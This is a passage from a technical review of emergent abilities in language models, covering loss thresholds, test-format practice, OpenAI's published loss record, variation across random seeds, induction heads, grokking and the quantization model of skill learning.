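Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the GSM8K collection of mathematical word problems, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. At a loss of 2.2, a model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of about 11% (the geometric mean, e^(−2.2)).

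Scores rose gradually after the threshold, so the curve bends rather than jumps. This supports the usual definition's claim of unpredictability more than its claim of sharpness. Someone extrapolating from the flat stretch would have missed the later improvement, even with a smooth record of the loss.

The evidence is weaker for the threshold than for the shared curves. None of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above chance on these four benchmarks, so the value of 2.2 comes from the three long training runs. The four benchmarks also form two pairs of related tests, so they provide less independent evidence than four unrelated tests would.

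Du and colleagues checked whether the scoring rule had produced the bend. For MMLU and C-Eval, they replaced accuracy with the average probability that the model gave the right option. This average also stayed flat and then rose. They also used the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the right option and 0 for each wrong one). A model that gives each of four options 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

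The Brier score was already improving before the loss reached 2.2, but until then it was no better than 0.75, which a model can score by guessing. Suppose a model knows nothing about a four-option question, and gives 70% to one option at random and 10% to each of the others. Its average Brier score is 1.02. If it learns to spread its probability evenly, the score improves to 0.75, although the average probability of the right option is still 25%. A smooth Brier curve can therefore result from a model becoming less confident in its wrong guesses, so the early improvement does not necessarily mean that accuracy had hidden gradual progress. Falling confidence could also account for some of the smoothness that Schaeffer and colleagues found when they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks.

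On the strength of these results, Du and colleagues proposed a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. In symbols, the score above chance is zero while the loss L is above a threshold η, and f(L) below it, where f increases as the loss falls. This connects to model size through the scaling law

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

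where N is the number of parameters, N₀ and α are fitted constants, and L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets. The ability then appears at

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

Because α is small, the power −1/α is large in magnitude, so a slight error in the threshold becomes a big error in the predicted model size. With the exponent of 0.083 measured for Pythia, and L∞ set to zero, lowering the threshold by 10% makes the predicted model 3.6 times larger. A more basic difficulty is that nobody can measure the threshold η for an ability until some model has passed it. Du and colleagues do not guarantee that further thresholds exist beyond the sizes they tested.

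The definition works only within one training recipe. Loss depends on the tokenizer and the text, so a loss of 2.2 in these experiments is not equivalent to a loss of 2.2 in a model trained on something else. Du and colleagues cite Shin and colleagues, who found that models with low loss were not always good at learning from examples in a prompt once the training text changed. Du and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so the shared curves don't show that a model trained on degraded data would have the same skills as a model with equal loss trained on clean data.

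### From average loss to a right answer

Even a perfect forecast of pretraining loss would not be enough to predict a test score. The probability a model gives an answer is e^(−loss on that answer), but the pretraining loss is an average over every token in every document. Du and colleagues note that some documents have much higher losses than others. If the training data contained nothing like the question, the loss on the answer also depends on how well the network generalises, which may vary with its size.

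Multiple-choice tests add another step, because a model gets a question right only if the right option is more probable than each of the wrong ones. Take two imaginary models answering a question with four options:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the likeliest wrong option | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the other two together | 0.05 | 0.05 |
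| Loss on the right option | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| Right option's share of the four | 50% | 40% |
| Result | correct | wrong |

The larger model gives the right option twice the probability that the smaller model does, but still gets the question wrong. In both models, the probabilities of the four options add up to less than 1, because a language model also gives some probability to continuations that aren't on the list. The larger model gives those continuations less probability, and a tempting wrong option gains more from this than the right one does.

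Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability a model gives to the token that actually came next, not on how it divides the rest among the wrong tokens. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions depends on both, so a regular scaling law for loss is not enough to predict it. A forecaster would also need to know how the probabilities of the wrong options change on each question as models grow, because two models can give the same average probability to right and wrong options across a test and still get different numbers of questions right.

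Tests with written answers don't have this problem, because they have no list of wrong options, but under exact-match scoring one wrong token can make the whole answer count as wrong.

### Practice on the test format

A model can also fail a test because it has rarely seen questions in that format. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 public models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They plotted scores against compute, which they estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For the same compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU than older ones, and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

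From about that date, developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding instructions and question-and-answer material to the pretraining data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that the newer models had simply been trained on more material like the tests. They therefore fine-tuned every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before measuring MMLU, and on the same set of about 600,000 mathematical problems before measuring GSM8K. Afterwards the newer models led by only half a point on each benchmark, and the difference was not statistically significant.

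The practice also changed where the jump in MMLU scores occurred. In this experiment the researchers tested only the older models, at several stages of the fine-tuning. At each stage they fitted a curve that stays at chance up to some amount of compute and then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. They also fitted a straight line and recorded how much of the variation in scores it explained.

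| Practice questions | Compute at which scores leave chance (operations) | Variation explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

Without practice, scores began to rise at about the scale of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After practice on 64,000 questions, they began to rise at about the scale of the 410-million-parameter model, which is 23 times less compute. Most of the apparent jump became a steady climb, though the fitted curve still had a flat stretch among the very smallest models. The metric was accuracy throughout, so the change can't be due to scoring. When the researchers used the Brier score without the extra practice, the jump in MMLU remained, which agrees with the findings of Du and colleagues.

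Much of the late rise on MMLU seems to come from the format. The usual version lists four options and asks the model to pick one. In cloze evaluation, the prompt doesn't list the options, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Under cloze evaluation, MMLU scores improved more smoothly with compute, and newer models no longer beat older ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested ARC and HellaSwag, which normally use cloze evaluation. Newer models had no significant lead on these benchmarks in their usual form, but led by 12 and 11 points when the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's format.

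This suggests that the threshold at a loss of 2.2 on MMLU and C-Eval may partly mark the point at which models learned to handle lists of options, and that they learned much of the subject knowledge earlier and more gradually. That can't be the whole explanation, because GSM8K has no options to choose from and had the same threshold, while RACE, a reading test that also uses multiple-choice questions and solved examples, improved from the start. Du and colleagues think the difference is due to how hard the tests are.

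It is easier to judge for MMLU than for GSM8K whether fine-tuning brings out an existing skill or teaches a new one. The 64,000 practice questions used for MMLU contained roughly 19 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the tokens a Pythia model is pretrained on, and were not drawn from MMLU itself, so they can hardly have taught a small model the contents of 57 subjects. The material for GSM8K was about 200 million tokens of mathematics problems, which may well have taught some mathematics. The MMLU result looks more like the unlocking of existing abilities that Snell and colleagues described.

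Increasing the relevant material from 6,400 questions to 64,000, still a small amount, lowered the threshold tenfold. The size at which a skill appears therefore depends on how much relevant practice the training data contains, and some skills may seem to require large models only because such practice is scarce. If degraded data makes relevant practice scarcer still, the skill should appear only in larger models, or in none that anyone actually trains. But this is an inference from the opposite experiment, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues added concentrated practice after pretraining and removed nothing from the pretraining data. The effects of adding and removing practice may not be equal and opposite.

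### OpenAI's loss record

Before November 2026, companies rarely published the loss of their most capable models. That month, OpenAI released measurements for 13 of its models, beginning with GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a network to predict a very large body of data. Pachocki also proposes that developers use perplexity to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss, so the "log-perplexity" in OpenAI's graph is the loss itself.

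OpenAI measured every model's loss on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token therefore grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

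The bend in this graph isn't comparable to the bend at 2.2, because the horizontal axis here is the release date. The bend reflects what OpenAI did and when, and can't reveal a point at which networks suddenly learn better. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests a mundane explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of accumulated improvements within a few months. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same measurements plotted against training compute, which would help test this idea.

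The measurements also have weaknesses. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) says that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the company admits the test sample was small. It also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which the blog's author doubts. Ord has also pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code could exaggerate their general progress.

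The longest flat stretch in the loss record runs from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which had similar pretraining losses almost three years apart, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that period, and the blog attributes nearly all of the progress to post-training (everything after pretraining) and to the shift to models that reason at length before answering. Anyone who had tried to predict GPT-5.2's abilities from its pretraining loss would have expected something close to GPT-4.

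Since February 2026, the loss seems to have fallen much faster without a matching break in ECI and MCI, two general measures of capability. METR hypothesises that this gap may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises METR's research note, a type of publication that METR reviews less thoroughly than its usual reports.

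Anthropic responded to OpenAI by publishing a loss curve for its own models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan also stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve scientific problems, write code and act as an assistant. Raschka also points out that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction and not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it still matches perceived performance.

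None of this lets one look up the loss at which a given skill appears. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, said of the OpenAI graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear where on its vertical axis. Testing for thresholds like those of Du and colleagues would require scores on individual skills for the same 13 models before post-training.

### Progress at a fixed loss

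Public models allow a rough estimate of how much progress isn't reflected in pretraining loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. For each one, Ivanov measured the underlying pretrained model's loss on text and code newer than any of the models' training data, adjusting for differences between tokenizers. Ivanov measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks.

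A formula using only the loss and the release date explained 90% of the variation in the index. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points for each year later a model was released (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models of each period improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of that pace (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%) would have remained if pretraining loss had not changed. The results were similar whether Ivanov measured the loss on code, web pages or other text, which weakens the objection to OpenAI's use of code, at least for open models.

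This is consistent with the finding that models with equal loss have equal scores. Du and colleagues kept the training text and model design fixed and tested models straight after pretraining, whereas Ivanov compared models from different developers after post-training, which had improved over time. Loss predicts ability well when little else varies, but only partly when developers change their methods. Ivanov doesn't know whether the 52% figure would hold for the leading closed models.

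The index is also an average over many tests, so the good fit doesn't mean that loss can predict a particular skill. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, however capable it is. The opposite case matters more for rare skills, because a model could lack one entirely with almost no change in its average loss.

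## Repeated training runs and changes inside the network

Nearly all the curves described so far are based on one training run per model size, so a jump between two sizes could be partly due to chance.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small networks that differed only in their random seeds. The results were often bimodal, with most runs of a given size either clearly succeeding or clearly failing. They argue that this produces the sudden jumps in skill. As networks grow, the chance of success rises gradually, but someone who trains one network per size may see a failure at one size and a success at the next.

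### Addition and counting with hundreds of seeds

In the main experiment, the researchers trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers, so the networks needed a procedure that also works for longer sums. The researchers used a format in which each answer is written backwards, from the units up, with markers for the position of each digit, because earlier work had found that this helps. They trained 200 networks at each size, varying the number of layers and their width separately.

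None of the smallest networks could add 40-digit numbers. At many of the larger sizes, the runs' scores formed a low cluster and a high one. The most common score jumped at a certain size, much like a benchmark curve. But the share of runs scoring above 20% grew gradually, and so did the average score of those runs, apart from a sudden change between two and three layers.

The most common score across training runs can jump even when the average changes much less. Suppose successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 0%. If the share of successful runs grows from 45% to 55% between two model sizes, the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%, while the average rises only from 40.5% to 49.5%.

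The second task was counting from one number to another, with 250 seeds at each size. Networks were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60. Zhao and colleagues also drew the usual kind of graph, which follows a single seed number across sizes. The curve for seed 93 jumped, while the curve for seed 205 was nearly straight, although the data and settings were identical. A seed number gives unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so each curve is a series of separate draws. Of all 250 curves, seed 93's had the highest breakthroughness and seed 205's had the highest linearity, so they show how much curves can differ rather than how much they usually do.

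On the counting task, average accuracy in four-layer networks first fell and then rose as the layers became wider. The initial drop occurred because a smaller share of runs succeeded. Among runs that scored above 50%, average accuracy kept improving with width.

Part of the change with size is sudden. Networks with a single layer counted almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but none succeeded on the longer test, however wide. In the addition task, highly successful runs appeared suddenly once networks reached three layers or a certain width. Zhao and colleagues interpret this size as the minimum capacity needed for the skill. The most common score jumped only at a larger size, so plotting one run per size will tend to overestimate the threshold.

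### Clusters under a continuous measure

Exact-match scoring could by itself separate fairly similar networks into different clusters. If errors were independent, a network that gets each digit of a 40-digit answer right 99% of the time would score about 67%, while one with 90% accuracy per digit would score about 1.5%.

Zhao and colleagues therefore replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token in each answer, averaged over the test. Although this measure changes continuously with the network's predictions, the addition runs still fell into two clusters. In the counting task, the cluster of failed runs was more spread out but still visible at the sizes where exact match had separated the runs most clearly.

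Even a continuous measure can make evenly spread networks look like two groups. The researchers also plotted the lowest probability that a network gave to any correct token, which must lie between 0 and 1. Networks that differ a great deal can have almost the same value near either limit. Loss has a limit only at zero, so a separate cluster of runs with high loss is stronger evidence of distinct groups.

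### Less relevant data, fewer successful runs

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for their next experiment Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a public model with about half a billion parameters, and reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and practice questions for the MMLU exam, using 80 different resets for each mixture. They also ran a similar experiment on a version with 1.5 billion parameters.

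| Model | Share of practice questions | MMLU accuracy across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | near 0% in most runs |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | one cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion | over 20% | around 25% or more in all runs |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | around 25% or more in all runs |

A score near zero, far below chance, means the model usually failed to produce a valid answer, so the skill was mostly handling the multiple-choice format. Handling this format also accounted for much of the late rise in MMLU scores that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied.

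The distribution of loss on the MMLU answers across runs also had more than one peak at the 10% mixture, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). At 5%, the runs formed clusters in loss that were not visible in accuracy. By contrast, the distribution of average loss on the training text had one smooth peak across the 80 runs.

The comparison between the two model sizes is harder to interpret. The larger model made five passes over its training data and the smaller one made only two, so extra training may explain part of the larger model's advantage. The paper's appendix also reports only 20 runs per mixture for the larger model.

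In their grammar experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained networks from scratch to turn a statement into a question by moving a verb to the front. For example, "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The correct rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary verb. A network that always moves the first auxiliary verb would instead produce "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The only hints about which rule was correct came from other sentences, which the network just had to copy. Some of these had a clause in the middle, which encourages the correct rule, and the rest had a simpler structure.

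When the share of informative sentences reached 10%, average accuracy on the test jumped from near zero to about 80%. Individual runs at that share scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%. Failures continued at higher shares, and some of the 80 runs learned the wrong rule even when all the copied sentences were informative. The researchers suggest that these sentences may have been too alike. If so, degraded data could be harmful even when it contains plenty of examples.

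The results also depended on network size. When 90% of the sentences were informative, networks with three layers clustered around 70% and followed neither rule consistently, while most networks with six layers scored 100% and some scored 0%. An average of 70% could therefore come from networks that all score near 70% or from a mix of networks that score 100% and 0%.

These experiments suggest that when training data loses relevant material, a run is less likely to learn the skill at all. Comparing one model trained on clean data with one trained on degraded data is therefore not enough to measure the effect. Suppose the loss of rare content lowers the chance of success from 90% to 50%. The clean model would succeed and the degraded one fail in only 45% of comparisons. The two models would have the same result in 50%, and the degraded model would do better in 5%. Even ten runs of each kind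 would typically give nine successes against five, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in seven if the degradation had no effect.

The Qwen experiment is weaker evidence than the grammar experiment that a skill may never form. The model had already learned to answer multiple-choice questions before the reset, and most of its parameters kept their trained values, so it was partly relearning the skill. Raising the share of practice questions also increased their number, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered. The networks trained from scratch were small and learned artificial tasks. Nobody has repeated the pretraining of a leading model hundreds of times to see whether its skills depend as much on chance.

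### Attention patterns and induction heads

Researchers have looked inside the networks to find out what separates a successful run from a failed one. Most language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. For each token in a text, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the head gathers from each token. The full set of weights for a text is the head's attention pattern. Early in training, the weights are usually spread over many tokens. Later, a head may put nearly all its weight on one or two tokens, which is called a sparse pattern.

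The best-known example is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. Given the text A B C A B, it helps the model predict C. A head in an earlier layer first adds to each token information about the token before it. The induction head then attends to the token that previously followed B, which is C, and raises the probability of C. This is a simple form of in-context learning, the use of information from the prompt.

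According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, these heads appeared at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens in the models Olsson and colleagues studied. In-context learning improved sharply at the same time, and there was a small bump in the loss. To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues built the earlier head's function into the network's design. With this change, one-layer networks acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise never do, and deeper networks acquired it sooner.

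Induction heads depend on the training data. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained 60 small transformers on artificial text based on the word-pair statistics of real English. They controlled how often a token recurred after an earlier appearance (f) and how often the same token followed it as before (r). Heads formed only if both numbers were high enough. The fitted boundary was

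r = 0.156 × f^(−0.378).

If 10% of tokens are repeats of this kind, the same continuation has to follow about 37% of the time for heads to form. If only 1% are, it has to follow about 89% of the time. When it followed only 10% of the time, no heads formed, however common the repeats were. A copying skill can therefore fail to appear because the pattern is too rare or because too many of its examples are misleading. But Aoyama and colleagues trained only one network for each combination, so chance may have decided some of the cases near the boundary.

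Rare content also seems to help. In another experiment near the boundary, heads formed only when word frequencies followed Zipf's law and the words fell into categories. Barez and colleagues describe a related result by Chan and colleagues, who trained transformers on artificial sequences. In-context learning emerged only when similar items appeared in bursts and the data had a long tail of rare classes. Removing rare items from training data could therefore damage a general skill as well as knowledge of those items.

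Aoyama and colleagues could predict when induction heads would appear from the number of sequences per training step and the length of those sequences. Model size made no significant difference. Three seeds gave similar results in each of six settings. So it seems that a skill can appear abruptly but at a predictable time.

### Random timing in Pythia models

Baherwani and colleagues found much less regular timing in the Pythia models. They tested whether the models could continue a repeated sequence, complete a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continue a numbered list, and work out which of two people a sentence refers to. All four skills showed random timing and an advantage for larger models. The researchers counted a skill as present when the correct next token was the model's most probable choice.

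The probability of the right token, a continuous measure, stayed low in the plotted runs and then rose steeply between two neighbouring saved copies of the network. The copies were 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens. That is only 0.7% of the whole run, but it is long enough that the change could still have been gradual.

To see what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first copy that had the skill with the copy saved just before it. They gave both the same prompt and recorded the later copy's attention patterns. Then they replaced a single head's pattern in the earlier copy with that head's pattern from the later copy, changed nothing else, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. After testing every head this way, they replaced the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effect all at once.

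This recovered most of the improvement, though no single head was enough. The earlier copy could already produce the right answer once its heads drew information from the right tokens. In the sequence task, one important head had changed from spreading its attention fairly evenly to focusing on the previous token, and another had learned to focus on the token it needed to copy.

This evidence is stronger than a graph because it comes from an intervention. But the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used for the final measurement, and each main result came from a single prompt. As a check, they compared the important heads for several copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter model. The overlap was nearly five times what random choice would give, though in one run only 2 heads were common to all the prompts. The comparison left out three of the ten runs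 because they failed on at least one of the prompts, even though all ten had passed the original test.

Most benchmark scores vary much less between runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) examined ten runs at each of the same five sizes. On four benchmarks where all the models could score better than chance, only two of the 50 runs were more than two standard deviations from the average for their size, and the training loss had temporarily spiked in both. Each seed changed both the starting weights and the order of the data, so the differences cannot be attributed to either one alone.

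Models with similar scores may answer different questions correctly. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how much runs agreed on individual answers, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and found that agreement settled at about 0.5. Runs can therefore differ in what they can do even when their benchmark averages are similar. This is consistent with the tests by Baherwani and colleagues, in which skills varied between runs.

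### Tasks with a known attention pattern

Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also built tasks that have one. In one task, the network receives 16 random bits and has to output another 16. Each output bit depends on three particular input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The network has to learn which three input bits determine each output bit.

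Finding only two of the three input bits doesn't help, because the third is random and the prediction is still no better than chance. The training loss therefore shows little sign of progress until the network has found all three. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped each time the network learned one of the output bits. At the drop the researchers examined closely, two attention heads had focused on the right inputs at the same time. When the researchers biased every head towards the correct pattern from the start, the network learned smoothly and almost at once.

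With 16 bits, the task was hardest when each output depended on about half of them. This may be because there are more possible patterns to distinguish. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, but 12,870 ways to choose 8, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. With 32 bits, the networks learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them.

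In the other task, each cell in a row of coloured cells depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. The pattern was simple, but longer rows made it harder to find. With 512 cells per row, the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps. With a bias towards the right pattern, they began to make progress after about 100 steps for every row length.

More attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the right pattern independently, so extra heads improve the odds that one finds it. This would explain why larger models, which usually have more heads, learn skills earlier and more reliably. It could also explain part of the effect of seeds, since the starting weights determine where each search begins.

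Partial knowledge may help more with real language than with these tasks. It is useless for predicting whether a count is odd or even, but a model that half understands a sentence can often guess the next word better than one that doesn't understand it at all. The artificial patterns also depended on position, while induction heads depend on the content of the text. The Pythia experiments covered only elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for more advanced skills in larger models.

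The researchers see their results as support for Michaud and colleagues' theory of quanta. In this theory, networks learn many indivisible skills one by one, yet the average loss falls smoothly.

### Grokking and hidden progress

A skill that seems to appear suddenly can also build up slowly inside the network. Power and colleagues described the clearest case in 2022 and called it grokking. They trained small networks on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The networks soon got every training example right, but their accuracy on new examples stayed near chance for many more steps before rising sharply.

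Nanda and colleagues later found that such a network adds numbers using trigonometric identities. They then measured how much of this procedure was present in each copy of the network saved during training, and found that it had grown gradually throughout the plateau. Barez and colleagues explain that accuracy rose sharply when the procedure was complete and took over from memorised answers, which the network then lost. Researchers call such measurements progress measures. They have nearly always constructed them after a skill has appeared, so the measures don't yet offer a reliable way to forecast when one will.

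In grokking, the training loss is low long before the skill appears, whereas in the bit task it fell abruptly as the network learned. Grokking experiments also usually repeat a small dataset many times, unlike most language-model pretraining.

Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between memorising and generalising circuits. According to Barez and colleagues, this explanation also predicted "ungrokking", which later experiments confirmed. In ungrokking, a network that has learned the general rule goes back to memorising after further training on too few examples. This is direct evidence that a skill can be lost when its training data shrinks, though only in a small network trained on an artificial task.

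### A stricter test for emergence

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) sets out in detail the stricter definition of emergence that Berti and colleagues favour. It takes the term from the study of complex systems. Describing a fluid molecule by molecule requires the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics predicts the fluid's behaviour from a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. The fluid's properties are emergent because this shorter description is enough to predict its behaviour.

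For a neural network, the equivalent would be a small set of internal quantities that explain and predict a behaviour without reference to the individual weights. Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- scaling, in which adding parts produces a new organisation with a simpler description
- criticality, in which a rapid change brings about such an organisation
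- compression, in which the network uses compressed internal representations to do better
- novel bases, in which it finds a new internal "alphabet" for regularities in its data
- generalisation, in which abilities gained on one task help with different ones.

Sudden success need not involve any of these, since an ordinary computer program may also fail completely until someone adds its last component. Krakauer and colleagues apply an especially strict standard to language models because training adjusts every part of the network using vast amounts of human knowledge, so the data could simply have programmed in an impressive ability.

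Berti and colleagues turn this into three practical questions: whether a simple internal mechanism tracks the ability, whether changing that mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether the mechanism explains the behaviour well enough that one can ignore the individual weights.

Zhao and colleagues measured only what the networks could do, so their repeated runs don't address any of the three. This doesn't weaken their evidence that runs succeed or fail at a skill as a whole. A complete failure matters to someone who depends on the skill, whether or not the successful networks contain a simple mechanism.

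A paper by Hong and Hong (2025), *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, has a similar limitation. They trained a tiny model on Shakespeare and found an abrupt change in the statistics of the words it produced. This is compatible with a reorganisation inside the network, but their evidence comes from the output alone.

In the Pythia experiments of Baherwani and colleagues, attention patterns changed as the skill appeared, and copying them brought the skill out early, so the answer to the first two questions is largely yes. The third question is harder to answer because the researchers copied complete patterns from a model that already had the skill, and didn't show that a short description of those patterns would work as well. They did have such a description for the artificial tasks, and using it to bias the attention heads made learning almost immediate.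 The evidence on induction heads comes closer to answering the third question for a real language model, because a two-step rule describes what the heads do and experiments with the redesigned networks showed that the mechanism matters.

Grokking in modular arithmetic probably meets the test best. A few trigonometric operations describe how the network reaches its answers, and their gradual growth explains its late success. This example also supports the claim that a real internal reorganisation can be gradual.

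Krakauer and colleagues are more cautious about language models. One of their possible examples is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which seemed to form an internal map of the board. Later work described this map as a large "bag of heuristics", which would not be much of a simplification. They see more promise in a study where the loss fell as a network acquired a new internal structure for syntax. Berti and colleagues note that most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed have not yet been tested in this way.

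## Mathematical models of skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud and colleagues call their theory of quanta the quantization model and use it to derive a scaling law. The name comes from Max Planck's 1900 assumption that energy is divided into discrete chunks.

### Three premises

The model makes three assumptions:

- Skills are discrete, and a network's loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
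- Networks learn the most useful skills first. If all skills reduce the loss equally whenever they apply, this means the most frequently used ones. A larger network or training set only adds skills from further down the same list.
- The frequencies follow a power law. The skill at rank k comes up with a probability p(k) proportional to k^(−β).

The exponent β must be greater than 1, because otherwise the probabilities of an infinite list of skills could not add up to 1. The simplest version of the model assumes that each prediction depends on just one skill.

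### From skills to a scaling law

Suppose that the loss on a prediction is b if the network lacks the necessary skill and a if it has it. Once the network has learned the n most common skills, its average loss is

L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …].

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that need a skill the network hasn't learned. It is roughly proportional to the integral of k^(−β) from n to infinity, which is n^(−(β−1))/(β−1). The remaining error, meaning the loss above its floor a, is therefore proportional to n^(−α), where α = β − 1.

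If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters can learn a number of skills proportional to N, and the remaining error falls as N^(−α).

To model how error depends on the amount of training data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs a fixed number of examples, τ, to learn any skill. A training set of D examples contains about D × p(k) examples of skill k, so the last skill learned is skill n, where D × p(n) = τ. This makes n proportional to D^(1/β), and the remaining error falls as D^(−(β−1)/β).

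The table shows the results for β = 1.4 and τ = 100.

| Skills learned (n) | Predictions that need an unlearned skill | How often skill n comes up | Training examples required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 1.3% | 7,800 |
| 100 | 13% | 0.051% | 196,000 |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 0.0020% | 4.9 million |

Each row has ten times as many skills as the one above but requires 25 times as many examples, because most of the added data covers skills that the network already has.

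Learning the hundredth skill reduces the average loss by only 0.051% of b − a. Many such steps together look like a smooth curve, but a test of the hundredth skill alone shows the network going from failure to success.

If this is right, both sides of the dispute over metrics are partly right. The jumps that Wei and colleagues collected could be real, since scores should jump on a test that depends on one skill, or on several with similar frequencies. Scores should improve steadily on a test that draws on skills with a wide range of frequencies, as they did on most BIG-bench tasks. Scoring rules could still create some jumps, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued, but a smooth average would not show that each of its components improves smoothly. Michaud and colleagues add that researchers could forecast when a skill will appear by estimating how often it would help with predictions in the training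 data.

Other researchers have built on the model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, uses it to argue that network designs able to express more kinds of computation can learn more skills with the same parameters and data.

### Five hundred parity tasks

Michaud and colleagues designed their 500 artificial tasks to satisfy the premises. Each input began with 500 control bits, one of them switched on to indicate the task, followed by 100 random bits. The network had to predict whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. With β = 1.4, the most common task came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

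The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more frequent tasks, while the average loss fell smoothly along an approximate power law. In theory, a task ten times rarer should take ten times as many training steps, but it took only about 6.5 times as many. The average loss therefore fell faster during training than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29.

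When the researchers varied the size of the training set, the number of tasks learned was close to the predicted D^(1/β). But this count included tasks that the networks learned after their average test loss had reached its minimum, the point at which developers often stop training. Stopping there can leave a network without rare skills that it could have learned from the same data.

In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) obtained similar results with 64 parity tasks. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the typical drop on a single task. The network tended to learn more frequent tasks sooner, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between a task's frequency and the time taken to learn it.

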